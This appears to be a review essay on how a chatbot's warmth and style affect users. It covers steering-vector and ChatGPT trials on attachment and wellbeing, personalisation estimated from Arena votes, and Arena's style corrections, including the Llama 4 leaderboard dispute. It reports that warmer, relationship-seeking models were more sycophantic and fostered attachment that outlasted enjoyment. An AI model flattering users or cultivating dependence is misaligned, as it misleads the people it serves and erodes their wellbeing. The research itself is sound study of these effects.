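Ibrahim and colleagues tested warm models' answers but did not study people using the models day after day. In two randomised trials, people talked to a warm or a neutral chatbot for four weeks while researchers tracked their attachment to it and their wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set the chatbot's style with a steering vector. A team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used a system prompt.

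### Five strengths of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues varied a trait they call relationship-seeking. A model with this trait jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had life experiences, gradually reveals more about itself and acts as if it has a stake in the user's life. At the other extreme, a relationship-avoiding model is cold, formal and functional. The trait includes more than a warm tone, since a model can be kind without claiming to have had life experiences.

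To build the vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then trained the vector directly, instead of subtracting one average from another as is done for persona vectors. They adjusted its numbers until adding it to Llama 3.1 70B's activations made the relationship-seeking reply in each pair more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely. The trial used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is the ordinary model.

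Steering gave the researchers more control than prompting over how relationship-seeking the replies were, though prompting would have been simpler. An automatic grader scored this from 1 to 10. Each unit of steering strength raised the score by 2.39 points, while the equivalent change in a prompt's wording raised it by 1.83 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 on GPT-4o.

Users can also change a prompted model's style by asking. If a lonely participant with a cold chatbot could ask it to be a friend, the warm and cold groups might end up with much the same chatbot. The researchers simulated such requests halfway through conversations. Scores for the prompted models moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while scores for models steered at a strength of 1.5 in either direction moved by less than 0.25. The trial used weaker steering, so its participants may have had slightly more influence over the chatbot's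 style. The unsteered Llama changed about as easily as the prompted models, so the main results leave it out and compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

Before the trial, 297 people took part in a calibration study to check that the vector worked as intended. Each participant read three prepared conversations at different steering strengths and had a live one. They rated these on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and for clarity, coherence and grammar. In other tasks, they ranked several replies, or several models they were chatting with at once, from most to least relationship-seeking. Perceived relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with steering strength, and coherence showed no significant trend. The researchers also tried strengths of 1.5 and −1.5 but left them out of the trial.

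On twelve standard tests, most of the steered model's scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the ordinary model's across the range of steering strengths used in the trial. Sycophancy was an exception, rising from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The warm models were therefore probably more sycophantic too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### More engaging, but no more helpful

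The trial ran between April and June 2025 and enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one strength for all four weeks. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, or 20 times in all. Half discussed personal matters such as health, work and relationships, and half debated UK policies with a model that argued in favour. The researchers also gave half the participants a model that remembered earlier conversations, but this memory made little difference to most results.

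After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was, each from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the warm models 7.40 points more engaging than the cold ones and 5.44 points more likeable. The difference in helpfulness was only 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29), so a true difference of more than about two points in either direction is unlikely.

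The warm and cold models may still have differed in accuracy. The trial didn't check whether what they told people was correct, and its topics gave participants few chances to notice errors like those Ibrahim and colleagues found in warm models.

The figure of 7.40 also doesn't measure how much warmth adds to an ordinary assistant, because it compares warm models with cold ones. The distinction matters because the ratings did not rise steadily with the dose. They peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

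rating = constant + aλ + bλ² + cλ³

where λ is the steering strength. For engagement and likeability, a was positive and the other two coefficients were negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 5 and that b and c are both −3. Compared with the ordinary model, the five settings from coldest to warmest would then score −5, −2.9, 0, 1.4 and −1. The warm settings would beat the cold ones by 4.1 points on average, but nearly all of that gap would come from people disliking coldness. Warmth itself would add only 0.2 points.

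The real coefficients differ, but the example shows why the trial's main comparison doesn't justify making a standard assistant warmer. Kirk and colleagues think that very strong relationship-seeking puts people off much as an almost human robot does, because people don't expect a machine to gush or describe its past. Given the calibration study, incoherent replies are an unlikely explanation.

Many commercial models may already be fairly close to the peak. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model scored about the same as Llama steered at 0.28. If that comparison holds, another small increase in warmth might still please users, but a large one would probably backfire. However, the estimate relies on one automatic judge and a single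 reply to each prompt, and the models are now at least a year old.

### How the appeal wore off

In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19.

Slightly more than half of the fall came from people growing to like the cold models, though Kirk and colleagues describe it as habituation, meaning that a pleasure fades with repetition. A developer who tests a plain style on new users will therefore underestimate how much those users will like it a few weeks later. The warm models were still ahead at the end. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold models would have caught up about twelve sessions later, but the trial can't show whether that would have happened.

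Part of the change may also come from how people used the rating scale. Each participant used only one version of the model, so someone who gives a curt chatbot a 60 after two weeks may mean "good, for this one". The helpfulness ratings of the warm and cold models were about equal to begin with, so they had little room to converge. The researchers nevertheless take the lack of convergence as evidence that only the pleasure wears off. Letting participants try the opposite version in a final session would have been a better test, because someone who had really tired of warmth should welcome the change.

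The topic of conversation had a similar effect. At the start, people who discussed personal matters rated the model 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than people who debated policy did. Over the whole month, they rated it no more engaging and 4.34 points less helpful. Perhaps a model runs out of new things to say about someone's troubles, while debating a new policy each day gives it fresh material.

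### Attachment

The researchers also measured attachment, mostly through questions at the end of each week. The table shows how much higher people with warm models scored than people with cold ones, on scales of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | 14.48 |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the model | 10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 |
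| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | 5.83 |
| Relying on the model between sessions | 2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.47 |

Most people still considered the model more of a tool than a friend, whichever version they had. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. Comfort in sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 and was high for every version, even the cold ones.

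Sadness at the end of the week rose by 1.92 points per week on average, and faster with warmer models. People also felt less and less understood, again with a faster decline for warmer models. Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. On this reading, people with warm models wanted the conversations more while liking them less.

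The evidence that sadness grew is less clear than the evidence that enjoyment declined. Most of the increase in sadness came in the fourth and final week, when participants were about to lose the model permanently. The question that week was about this loss, whereas in the first three weeks it was about a break until Monday. Some of the increase probably reflects that change rather than gradually growing attachment.

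The researchers also tested behaviour, which avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down, and that they could either say goodbye to their model or finish immediately. The pay was the same, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of 1,506 other people from the same pool who had talked to a model only once. The researchers describe the month-long users as twice as likely to say goodbye, but the doubled odds imply that about 28% of the single-session group did so, which makes the month-long users about 1.6 times as likely.

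Warm and cold models did not differ significantly in this test, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Their reasons may have been different, and some may have hoped for a kind reply at last but received a formal acknowledgement. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other settings.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at leaving it rose or fell during the month. Both rose for 45%, and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% became sadder to leave a model they liked less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one. The figure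 was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm model to people who debated policy with a cold one.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this measure, which counts anyone whose liking trended down and whose sadness trended up, however slightly. Ratings of warm models fell on average, which by itself puts more of their users in the group whose liking declined. The result shows that some people's enjoyment fell while their attachment rose, and that warmth made this more common, but it isn't evidence that one in 23 users developed a harmful habit.

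### No measured gain in wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The estimated difference in final emotional health between people with warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. (A standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average.) For social health, the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

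These intervals are narrow enough that the trial would probably have detected a difference in emotional health, for better or worse, of even a tenth of a standard deviation between the warm and cold styles. Warm models did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, by 2.53 points out of 100 more than cold models, but this benefit shrank over the month.

It is harder to tell whether either style was better than no chatbot. The researchers compared the month-long users with people who had a single session, but they didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. Those who spent the month discussing personal matters had about the same emotional health as the single-session group. Those who debated policy did better, by 0.09 standard deviations. The published interval for that estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, is oddly lopsided, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

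### ChatGPT with an engaging or a neutral voice

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT tested style using three versions of ChatGPT. Two groups used Advanced Voice Mode, which allows spoken conversation, with extra instructions at the end of its usual system prompt. The third group used text, with no added personality.

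The instructions for the neutral voice told ChatGPT to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and to keep the same tone whatever the user was feeling. They also told it to give clear, concise answers, restrain its emotions and keep the interaction professional and distant. The instructions for the engaging voice told it to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions when appropriate. The neutral instructions also asked for accurate information without unnecessary embellishment, so the two voices may have differed in content as well as tone.

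The researchers combined each version with each of three kinds of daily task, which made nine groups. Some participants received personal prompts, such as asking for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received practical prompts, such as asking how to budget, and the rest chose their own topics. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and those who completed the study received $100.

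Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 (39%) met the completion requirements, which included filling in every weekly survey and holding at least ten conversations in the assigned mode. That leaves about 109 people in each of the nine groups. If people who found the neutral voice unpleasant were more likely to drop out, the results would make that voice look better than it was.

The trial had four main outcomes: loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use. None measures helpfulness or accuracy. The researchers recorded loneliness and social contact at the start, but first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week. The measured changes in dependence and problematic use would therefore miss any effect the voices had in those first days, when Kirk and colleagues found that warmth was most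 appealing.

### A result that disappeared

In the first analysis, from March 2025, both voices seemed better than text. Phang and colleagues reported that people who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who used text for the same amount of time. This advantage shrank with heavier use, and among heavier users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those with text.

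In a later version of the analysis, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report no significant effects of the assigned chatbot version or task on any of the four outcomes. The earlier finding that a neutral voice became harmful with heavy use is therefore a poor reason to avoid a neutral style, and the apparent benefits of voice are no better supported.

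The first analysis also shows how comparing people with equal usage can mislead. Suppose an engaging voice keeps people talking for ten minutes a day instead of five, and the longer conversations make them more dependent. Comparing only people who talked for ten minutes would hide this harm, because it would ignore the voice's effect on how long they talked. The largest share of the heaviest tenth of users came from the group with the engaging voice and a free choice of topic. With about 109 people in each group, this could be chance, but it is a reason to compare everyone who received each voice, whatever their usage.

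Automatic classifiers detected more signs of emotion, such as affection or personal questions, in the engaging voice than in the neutral one. Users did not clearly respond with more emotion of their own. The text version showed more signs of emotion than either voice, so it differed from the neutral voice in both medium and style. Only the comparison between the two voices isolates style.

### Heavy users

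Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes over the four weeks, but a few used it far longer. In the revised analysis, people who chose to use it more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Phang and colleagues had found the same pattern. Their heaviest users socialised less by the end and reported more dependence and problematic use.

Because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, this pattern doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. People who socialised less at the beginning also used it slightly more, so isolation may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so usage accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The trial does suggest that a neutral manner doesn't reliably protect users, since heavy users of the neutral voice also fared badly.

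Emotional use of ChatGPT is very unevenly distributed. Phang and colleagues also analyzed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode outside the trial. Most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional use, while a few showed some signs in more than half of their conversations. If a style harmed only those few, the harm could easily fail to show up in an average over a thousand paid volunteers.

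### What each design can show

| | Kirk and colleagues | OpenAI and MIT |
|---|---|---|
| How they set the style | Steering vector, five strengths | System prompt, engaging or neutral |
| Medium | Text | Voice, plus a group using text |
| Participants | 2,028 enrolled; 91% of those who began finished | 2,539 recruited; 39% finished |
| Could users change the style? | Hardly, except at strength 0 | Possibly, through custom instructions |
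| Helpfulness ratings | After every conversation | Not a main outcome |
| Effect of style on attachment | Higher with warm models | No significant effect on dependence |
| Effect of style on wellbeing | None detected | None detected |
| Group with no chatbot | None | None |

The steering trial gives better evidence about a neutral style. Its groups were larger, few people dropped out, and each person rated the model up to 20 times. Participants also couldn't easily undo the style, whereas those in the ChatGPT trial could write custom instructions. The steering trial's results moderately favour a neutral style. People rated cold models as equally helpful, enjoyed them less at first, grew to like them more, and ended the month in the same emotional health. The ChatGPT trial is closer to ordinary use, because it used a real product and let people talk as long as they wanted, but it has less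 power to detect small differences. With about 327 users per version, a simple comparison of two groups would often miss a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation, although adjusting for people's starting scores helps.

The two results on attachment are therefore compatible. A warm style might make people somewhat sadder to stop using a chatbot without producing the more serious dependence that the ChatGPT trial tried to measure. The effect might also be weaker in voice conversations, or with a prompt that changed ChatGPT's manner less than the vector changed Llama's.

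Neither trial can show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) made that comparison in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* by asking a random half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier and more depressed, were less satisfied with their lives and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI still found the conversations pleasant.

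Fréget and colleagues didn't vary the style, so their results can't show whether a neutral chatbot would have done less harm. But the results do affect how the two trials should be read. If people do equally well with warm and cold models, both might be harmless, or both might be slightly harmful compared with calling a friend. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had a less discouraging result, finding no significant effect on people's social health after 21 days with a companion chatbot.

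### Why first impressions mislead developers

Developers usually train and choose models using people's judgments of single replies or short conversations. Kirk and colleagues argue that this favours warmth, because people find it most appealing at first. In their trial, the warm chatbots' engagement advantage was 11 points in the first session, almost three times as large as in the twentieth.

An overestimate of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a warm update also makes replies longer, and the extra reading lowers engagement by six points in every session. The update would still be five points ahead on the first day and would pass the test. By the twentieth session it would be two points behind, and most of its regular users would be past their first day.

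Similarly, a chatbot's style can relieve loneliness just after a chat without reducing it over a longer period. In experiments described by Knowledge at Wharton, a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness as much as talking to a person, while a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it only slightly. Daily conversations over a week also left people feeling good. But in a two-week trial with 296 new students, reported in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Texting a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce it.

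Short tests can also miss effects. Among people who talked to Kirk's models only once, warmth made no significant difference to how many said goodbye, or to how much they expected to seek AI companionship a month later. Both effects appeared only in the group that had talked to a model for four weeks. A company that tested each update only in single sessions would have missed these signs of attachment before release.

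How often people return to a chatbot is an unreliable measure of satisfaction, because they may return out of attachment after they have come to enjoy it less. A warm model could therefore do better on first impressions and return visits while its users' satisfaction declined. Participants in both trials were paid to continue, so the ratings include some from people who would otherwise have left. To measure lasting satisfaction, a developer would have to assign styles at random, ask the same people for ratings over several weeks, and follow up with those who stop using the product.

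## Fitting the style to the individual user

Both four-week trials assigned styles at random and compared group averages, which can hide strong but opposing tastes. If half of a chatbot's users love emoji and half hate them, adding emoji to every reply will hardly change the average rating. Adding them only for the people who love them would please everyone. Fradkin, Si and Zervas estimate how much tastes differ, and how much an assistant could gain by following them, in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*.

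### Estimating tastes from votes

The estimates come from Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. Voters can also declare a tie or reject both replies. The researchers used 128,317 of these comparisons, all in English, from mid-2024 and mid-2025. They recorded thirteen features of each reply, including its length, tables, emoji, links and tone, and had a language model score its accuracy from 0 to 10.

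They then fitted a choice model, which gives each reply a total value, V. This is the sum of the values of its features, minus a penalty for inaccuracy, plus an allowance for whichever model wrote it. If the voter doesn't reject both replies, the chance of choosing reply A over reply B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

The values are measured in logits. Two replies of equal value each win half the time, and a reply with an advantage of 0.39 logits wins about 60% of the time.

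Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, mainly because people punished serious mistakes. For someone with average tastes, a reply that scores 7 for accuracy wins 73% of votes against an otherwise identical one that scores 3, but a reply that scores 10 wins only 57% against one that scores 7. A reply that is one standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long here) wins 60% of the time.

A long reply with a small error can therefore beat a short, perfect one. An accuracy score of 7 lowers the log-odds of winning by 0.29, but the extra length raises them by 0.39, so the long reply would win about 52% of votes. These estimates may undervalue accuracy, because voters can't reward accuracy they don't recognise and the scores are noisy. When a second AI judge rescored a sample, it put only 46% of the middling replies in the middle band again.

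Caoui had earlier used Arena votes to study how much people benefit from better models, and also found that substance matters most. Improvements in model intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and for 71% on coding tasks.

### How much tastes differ

The table shows how often a reply with a given feature beats an otherwise identical reply without it. The last column gives the share of users who prefer replies without the feature.

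| Feature | Win rate with average tastes | Users who prefer the reply without it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length (one standard deviation) | 60% | 9% |
| Table | 54% | 42% |
| Emoji | 52% | 46% |
| Link | 49% | 52% |
| Positive tone | 51% | Too imprecise to say |

People disagree most about links. On average, links make almost no difference, but someone whose liking for links is one standard deviation above average would choose the reply with a link 81% of the time, compared with 17% for someone one standard deviation below. People disagree much less about length, since nearly everyone prefers longer replies.

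People also differ in how much they care about accuracy. In the main version of the choice model, 16% of users give it no weight. A version in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate replies fits the votes equally well. Some of these people may simply have disagreed with the AI judge about which reply was right.

The results are weak evidence about warmth. Positive tone added only 0.04 logits on average, but the estimate of how much people's taste for it varies has a very wide margin of error. A large minority could want a flat, neutral assistant, and we couldn't tell from these data.

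These differences also may not be fixed traits. Arena seldom links votes by the same person, so Fradkin and colleagues inferred the spread of tastes from the overall pattern of votes, not by following individuals. If one person wants a table when comparing phones but not when asking for a poem, the choice model may treat this as a difference between two people. An assistant that remembered that this person "likes tables" would then wrongly use one for the poem.

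### Stating the user's tastes in the prompt

To test personal steering, the researchers created 100 simulated users by drawing sets of tastes from their estimates. They added each user's strongest tastes to the prompt as at most four instructions in plain English. One user's instructions were to keep answers short, make measured claims, and leave out links and emoji. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered each of 100 prompts once without instructions and once with each user's instructions.

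The choice model predicted that the intended user would prefer the steered reply to a new unsteered one 68% of the time. The average gain was 1.1 logits. If every gain were 1.1 logits, the win rate would be 1 / (1 + 0.33), or about 75%. The predicted rate is lower because gains vary and a large gain can't raise a win rate above 100%. For example, if steering gains nothing for one user and 2.2 logits for another, the average gain is 1.1, but the win rates are 50% and 90%, which average 70%.

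When the researchers scored the same steered replies using average tastes, the replies won 49% of the time. Results were similar for five other models, and the change under average tastes ranged from a loss of 0.23 logits to a gain of 0.02. This is partly by design, since the instructions describe how a user differs from the average. But a company that tested personalised replies on randomly chosen raters would probably conclude that personalisation had achieved nothing.

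An alternative to steering is to have several models answer and show the user the reply that suits them best. The table compares the options by their predicted win rates against Gemini's ordinary reply.

| Method | Replies written per request | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten models' replies for the average user | 10 | 52% |
| Best of ten models' replies for this user | 10 | 65% |
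| Gemini steered for this user | 1 | 68% |
| Best model for this user, steered | 1 | 72% |
| Best of six models' original and steered replies | 12 | 77% |

Steering one model thus works about as well as choosing among ten, and costs far less. The last method has the highest win rate, but the company pays for twelve replies to deliver one. Choosing the model first and then steering it achieves more than half of the possible improvement with a single reply.

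All these figures are for cases where the company already knows the user's exact tastes. In a simulation where it had to learn them from votes, instructions based on 40 votes achieved 63% of the full gain, while instructions based on five votes achieved less than 20%.

### Predictions without voters

Gemini wrote the steered replies, but the users were simulated and the choice model predicted their votes. The researchers used the same estimates of users' preferences to write the instructions and score the results. If the estimates exaggerate how much a user wants links, Gemini will add links and its replies will score higher as a result.

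Links account for 42% of Gemini's gain. The choice model gives a link the same value whether or not it works, and Fradkin and colleagues note that some of the links added by steering may not work. If links had no value, steering would win 61% of the time instead of 68%. That is slightly less often than choosing among ten models, which would win 64% of the time. Combining the two methods would still win 71% of the time.

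The scoring also leaves out anything outside the thirteen features and the accuracy score. Cho and colleagues found that asking for concise replies made them seem less expert, and this scoring might not show a loss like that. But changes in judged accuracy neither added much to Gemini's gain nor took much away from it, which suggests that instructions about format and length can be fairly safe.

Taking users' tastes literally is also risky. A program that picked the reply with the highest predicted value would ignore mistakes completely for the 16% of users who give accuracy no weight. Those users might still be harmed by a wrong answer about medicine, even if they had never voted against one. The program that chose among ten models for each user did select models with lower benchmark scores, averaging 63 compared with Gemini's 70.

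### A slider, a quiz or a guess

A company also has to decide how users should communicate their tastes. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this with people. They steered Gemma 2 9B with vectors for tastes in everyday planning, such as budget or luxury gifts and touristy or hip destinations. The steering therefore changed the chatbot's recommendations more than its tone, but the same controls could set warmth or formality.

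The three interfaces set the steering strength differently. Select gave users a slider from −100 to 100 that they could move at any time. Calibrate showed them pairs of replies before the conversation and used their choices to narrow in on a strength. Learn inferred the strength from what they wrote. For instance, if someone complained that the gifts were too expensive, it moved the steering towards budget options, and moved it further the more dissatisfied they sounded.

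Fourteen people from the United States and Canada used all three interfaces and a chatbot without steering, each for a different task. They had rated their own tastes beforehand, so the researchers could check how well each interface matched those tastes.

| Interface | Strength on the correct side of neutral | Average error, in points | People who favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select (slider) | 86% | 28 | 6 |
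| Calibrate (paired replies) | 86% | 41 | 3 |
| Learn (inferred from messages) | 57% | 50 | 5 |

Five people favoured Learn even though it was little better than chance at detecting which side of neutral their taste fell on. One of them said that learning from the conversation felt more natural. Select was the most accurate, but some people still chose a setting that contradicted the taste they had stated minutes earlier. One participant's answers in Calibrate produced a setting near the budget end, and he then asked the chatbot for diamond studs and designer jewellery. Many participants changed their minds during a task, so even an accurate reading of someone's taste may soon be out of date.

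Average ratings favoured steering only weakly. Of the three steered interfaces, Select, Calibrate and Learn, only Calibrate scored significantly higher than the ordinary chatbot for satisfaction. Bo and colleagues found much larger differences when they compared each person's favourite steered interface with the ordinary chatbot, and concluded that participants preferred some form of steering. However, the best of three ratings is usually higher than a single rating, even if all four chatbots are equally good. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem when they picked the best expert role for each question after seeing the answers. Bo and colleagues' participants also all used the ordinary chatbot first, so practice may have improved their experience of the others.

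The interviews are more informative about control. Participants disagreed about how much work they wanted to do, but many wanted to see what the chatbot had inferred and to correct it. One said of a false inference, "I would want to be able to stop that in its tracks". Another felt judged when the chatbot displayed a taste that she hadn't meant to express. Participants also said they felt more in control of their favourite interface whether or not it gave them more control, so reports of feeling in control can't show which design works best.

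These wishes suggest combining the methods. A chatbot could infer a starting style, show it to the user and let them adjust it. ChatGPT's menus for warmth and emoji already do part of this, but each has only three settings. Someone who mildly dislikes emoji would have to choose between "default" and "less".

### Twelve ready-made styles

An assistant could choose a complete persona for each user instead of adjusting separate features. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tried this in *PersonaFactory* while building a large set of artificial conversations. They wrote twelve reply styles, called model personas, including a relaxed, knowledgeable friend and an expert who gives compact answers without preamble. A language model chose a style for each simulated user based on details such as how the user types and feels about AI.

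The researchers then generated replies to 1,000 conversations in four ways: with no added instructions, with a description of the user, with the chosen style, or with both. A judging model detected the chosen style in 71% of replies written with the style alone, compared with 19% of ordinary replies. Replies written with both the style and the description suited the user better than ordinary replies in 61% of comparisons. But they did about as well as replies written with the description alone, winning 49% of comparisons and losing 51%.

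The model persona therefore made the style much easier to recognise without making it fit the user better. This is probably because a model given a description of the user already adapts its tone and length, so a ready-made style adds little. The choice of style still seemed to matter, since the matched style beat a randomly chosen one 60% to 40% in a smaller test. But the same language model picked the styles and judged the results, so its judgments may have been biased towards its own choices. No real users took part in these comparisons.

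The styles also affected content. The judge found that two ordinary replies to the same message had the same content about 60% of the time, but an ordinary reply and one written in a chosen style matched only 40% of the time. In another test, the system prompts in the original conversations set limits such as "under 80 words". Models obeyed the limit 86% of the time without a style and 58% with one, even though Doan and colleagues had told them to give such limits priority. A company that adds a personal style to another developer's assistant could therefore cause it to break that developer's rules.

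An assistant may be able to adapt to a user without being given a style or a description. Doan and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on conversations in which the replies had been written for each user, and another on the original conversations. They sent both copies the same requests, reworded in the voices of twelve simulated users. The copy trained on personal replies matched the users' formality and use of emoji more closely, and the content of its replies was about as stable. Taking cues from the user's writing may suit someone who writes casually and wants casual replies, but a person can type carelessly and want a formal answer.

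### When style wins votes meant for quality

Developers and journalists often cite Arena's leaderboard as a measure of which model is best. If voters reward length and formatting, a developer can raise a model's rank by changing the style of its answers without making them more helpful.

In August 2024, Arena's researchers introduced a correction, described by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The leaderboard gives each model a strength, β, and the difference between two models' strengths predicts how often one will beat the other. The correction adds terms for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. With only one style feature, the formula is

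P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

where z is the difference in style between the two replies and γ is how much voters reward it. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length, so replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ far more than replies of 500 and 520.

Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one in 60% of votes, an advantage of about 0.4 logits. If the extra length accounts for 0.3 of that, the models' strengths differ by only 0.1, and the wordy model would win about 52% of votes at equal length. In the real data, length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

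The correction can also take away credit that a model deserves. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, and the formula may treat some of that benefit as style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would be needed to separate the benefit from the effect of style. The correction uses one value of γ for everyone, so it removes the average voter's taste and can't produce a ranking for someone who dislikes emoji or wants short answers.

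In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. In Arena's votes, neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive replies beat them 64% of the time. Even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them for fun.

These results don't hold the quality of the replies constant. A cheerful reply may have won because a better model wrote it or because it was longer. Fradkin and colleagues controlled for accuracy, length and the model, and found that positive tone raised the win rate only from 50% to 51%. The two analyses classify tone differently and cover different votes, so the true effect of tone is uncertain, but it is probably smaller than the 64% suggests.

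The best-known dispute about style on Arena concerned Meta's Llama 4. Meta's release announcement of 5 April 2025 advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (reproduced in Willison, 2025). People could not download that version. Three days later, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the customised version's replies were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

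Arena then tested the version Meta had released to the public, which came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta replied that it tests many versions and had optimised the experimental one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not expressly forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "experimental". Arena later changed its policies.

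Tuning a model for chat may help it understand requests or give more useful answers, so the gap between the two versions doesn't measure the effect of style alone. But the experimental version fell in the rankings when Arena corrected for tone and emoji as well as formatting, which suggests that style accounted for part of its position.

Replacing the voters with language models wouldn't necessarily help. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that AI judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and stopped applying its style correction to the search leaderboard by default. In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it introduced a ranking that combines human preference with factual accuracy.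 Later that month it added automatic rankings based on reward models, which score replies using patterns learned from millions of users' votes. If those votes favoured long, cheerful replies, the reward models have probably learned to favour them too.

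## Whether users notice the steering

Arena's voters see two replies side by side, so they can easily spot a difference in style. Someone using an ordinary chatbot sees one reply at a time and can compare it only with replies they remember. If they don't notice that someone chose the style for them, they can't object to it or allow for its effects.

A user could notice that a chatbot's style is unusual, that it has changed, or that someone imposed it for a purpose. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister and gets a stiff, formal reply. They may find the formality odd, remember that the chatbot was chatty yesterday, or realise that someone imposed the style to make the chatbot, for example, more careful with people who sound upset.

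People can notice an odd style, or a change, without knowing the cause, as ChatGPT's users did with the goblins and with the switch to a more cautious model.

### Recognising a style

People recognise some styles well when researchers ask them to. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) prompted GPT-4o to collect donations for an invented wildlife charity in eight styles. Each style was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. In a preliminary check, 193 people each talked to one of the eight versions for three minutes and then tried to identify its style. Guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time, and "I am not sure" counted as wrong.

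Participants identified the chatbot's attitude 88.6% of the time, its style of reasoning 73.6% of the time and its authority 59.1% of the time. Some chatbots fell far below these averages. When the chatbot was optimistic and submissive, only 12 of 51 people recognised the submissiveness. At least 21 of the other 39 must have called it authoritative, since only 18 people in the whole check were unsure about authority. The researchers suggest that cheerfulness sounds confident. The prompt may also have failed to make the chatbot submissive, because in word counts, submissive chatbots differed reliably from authoritative ones only in saying "I" and "me" more often.

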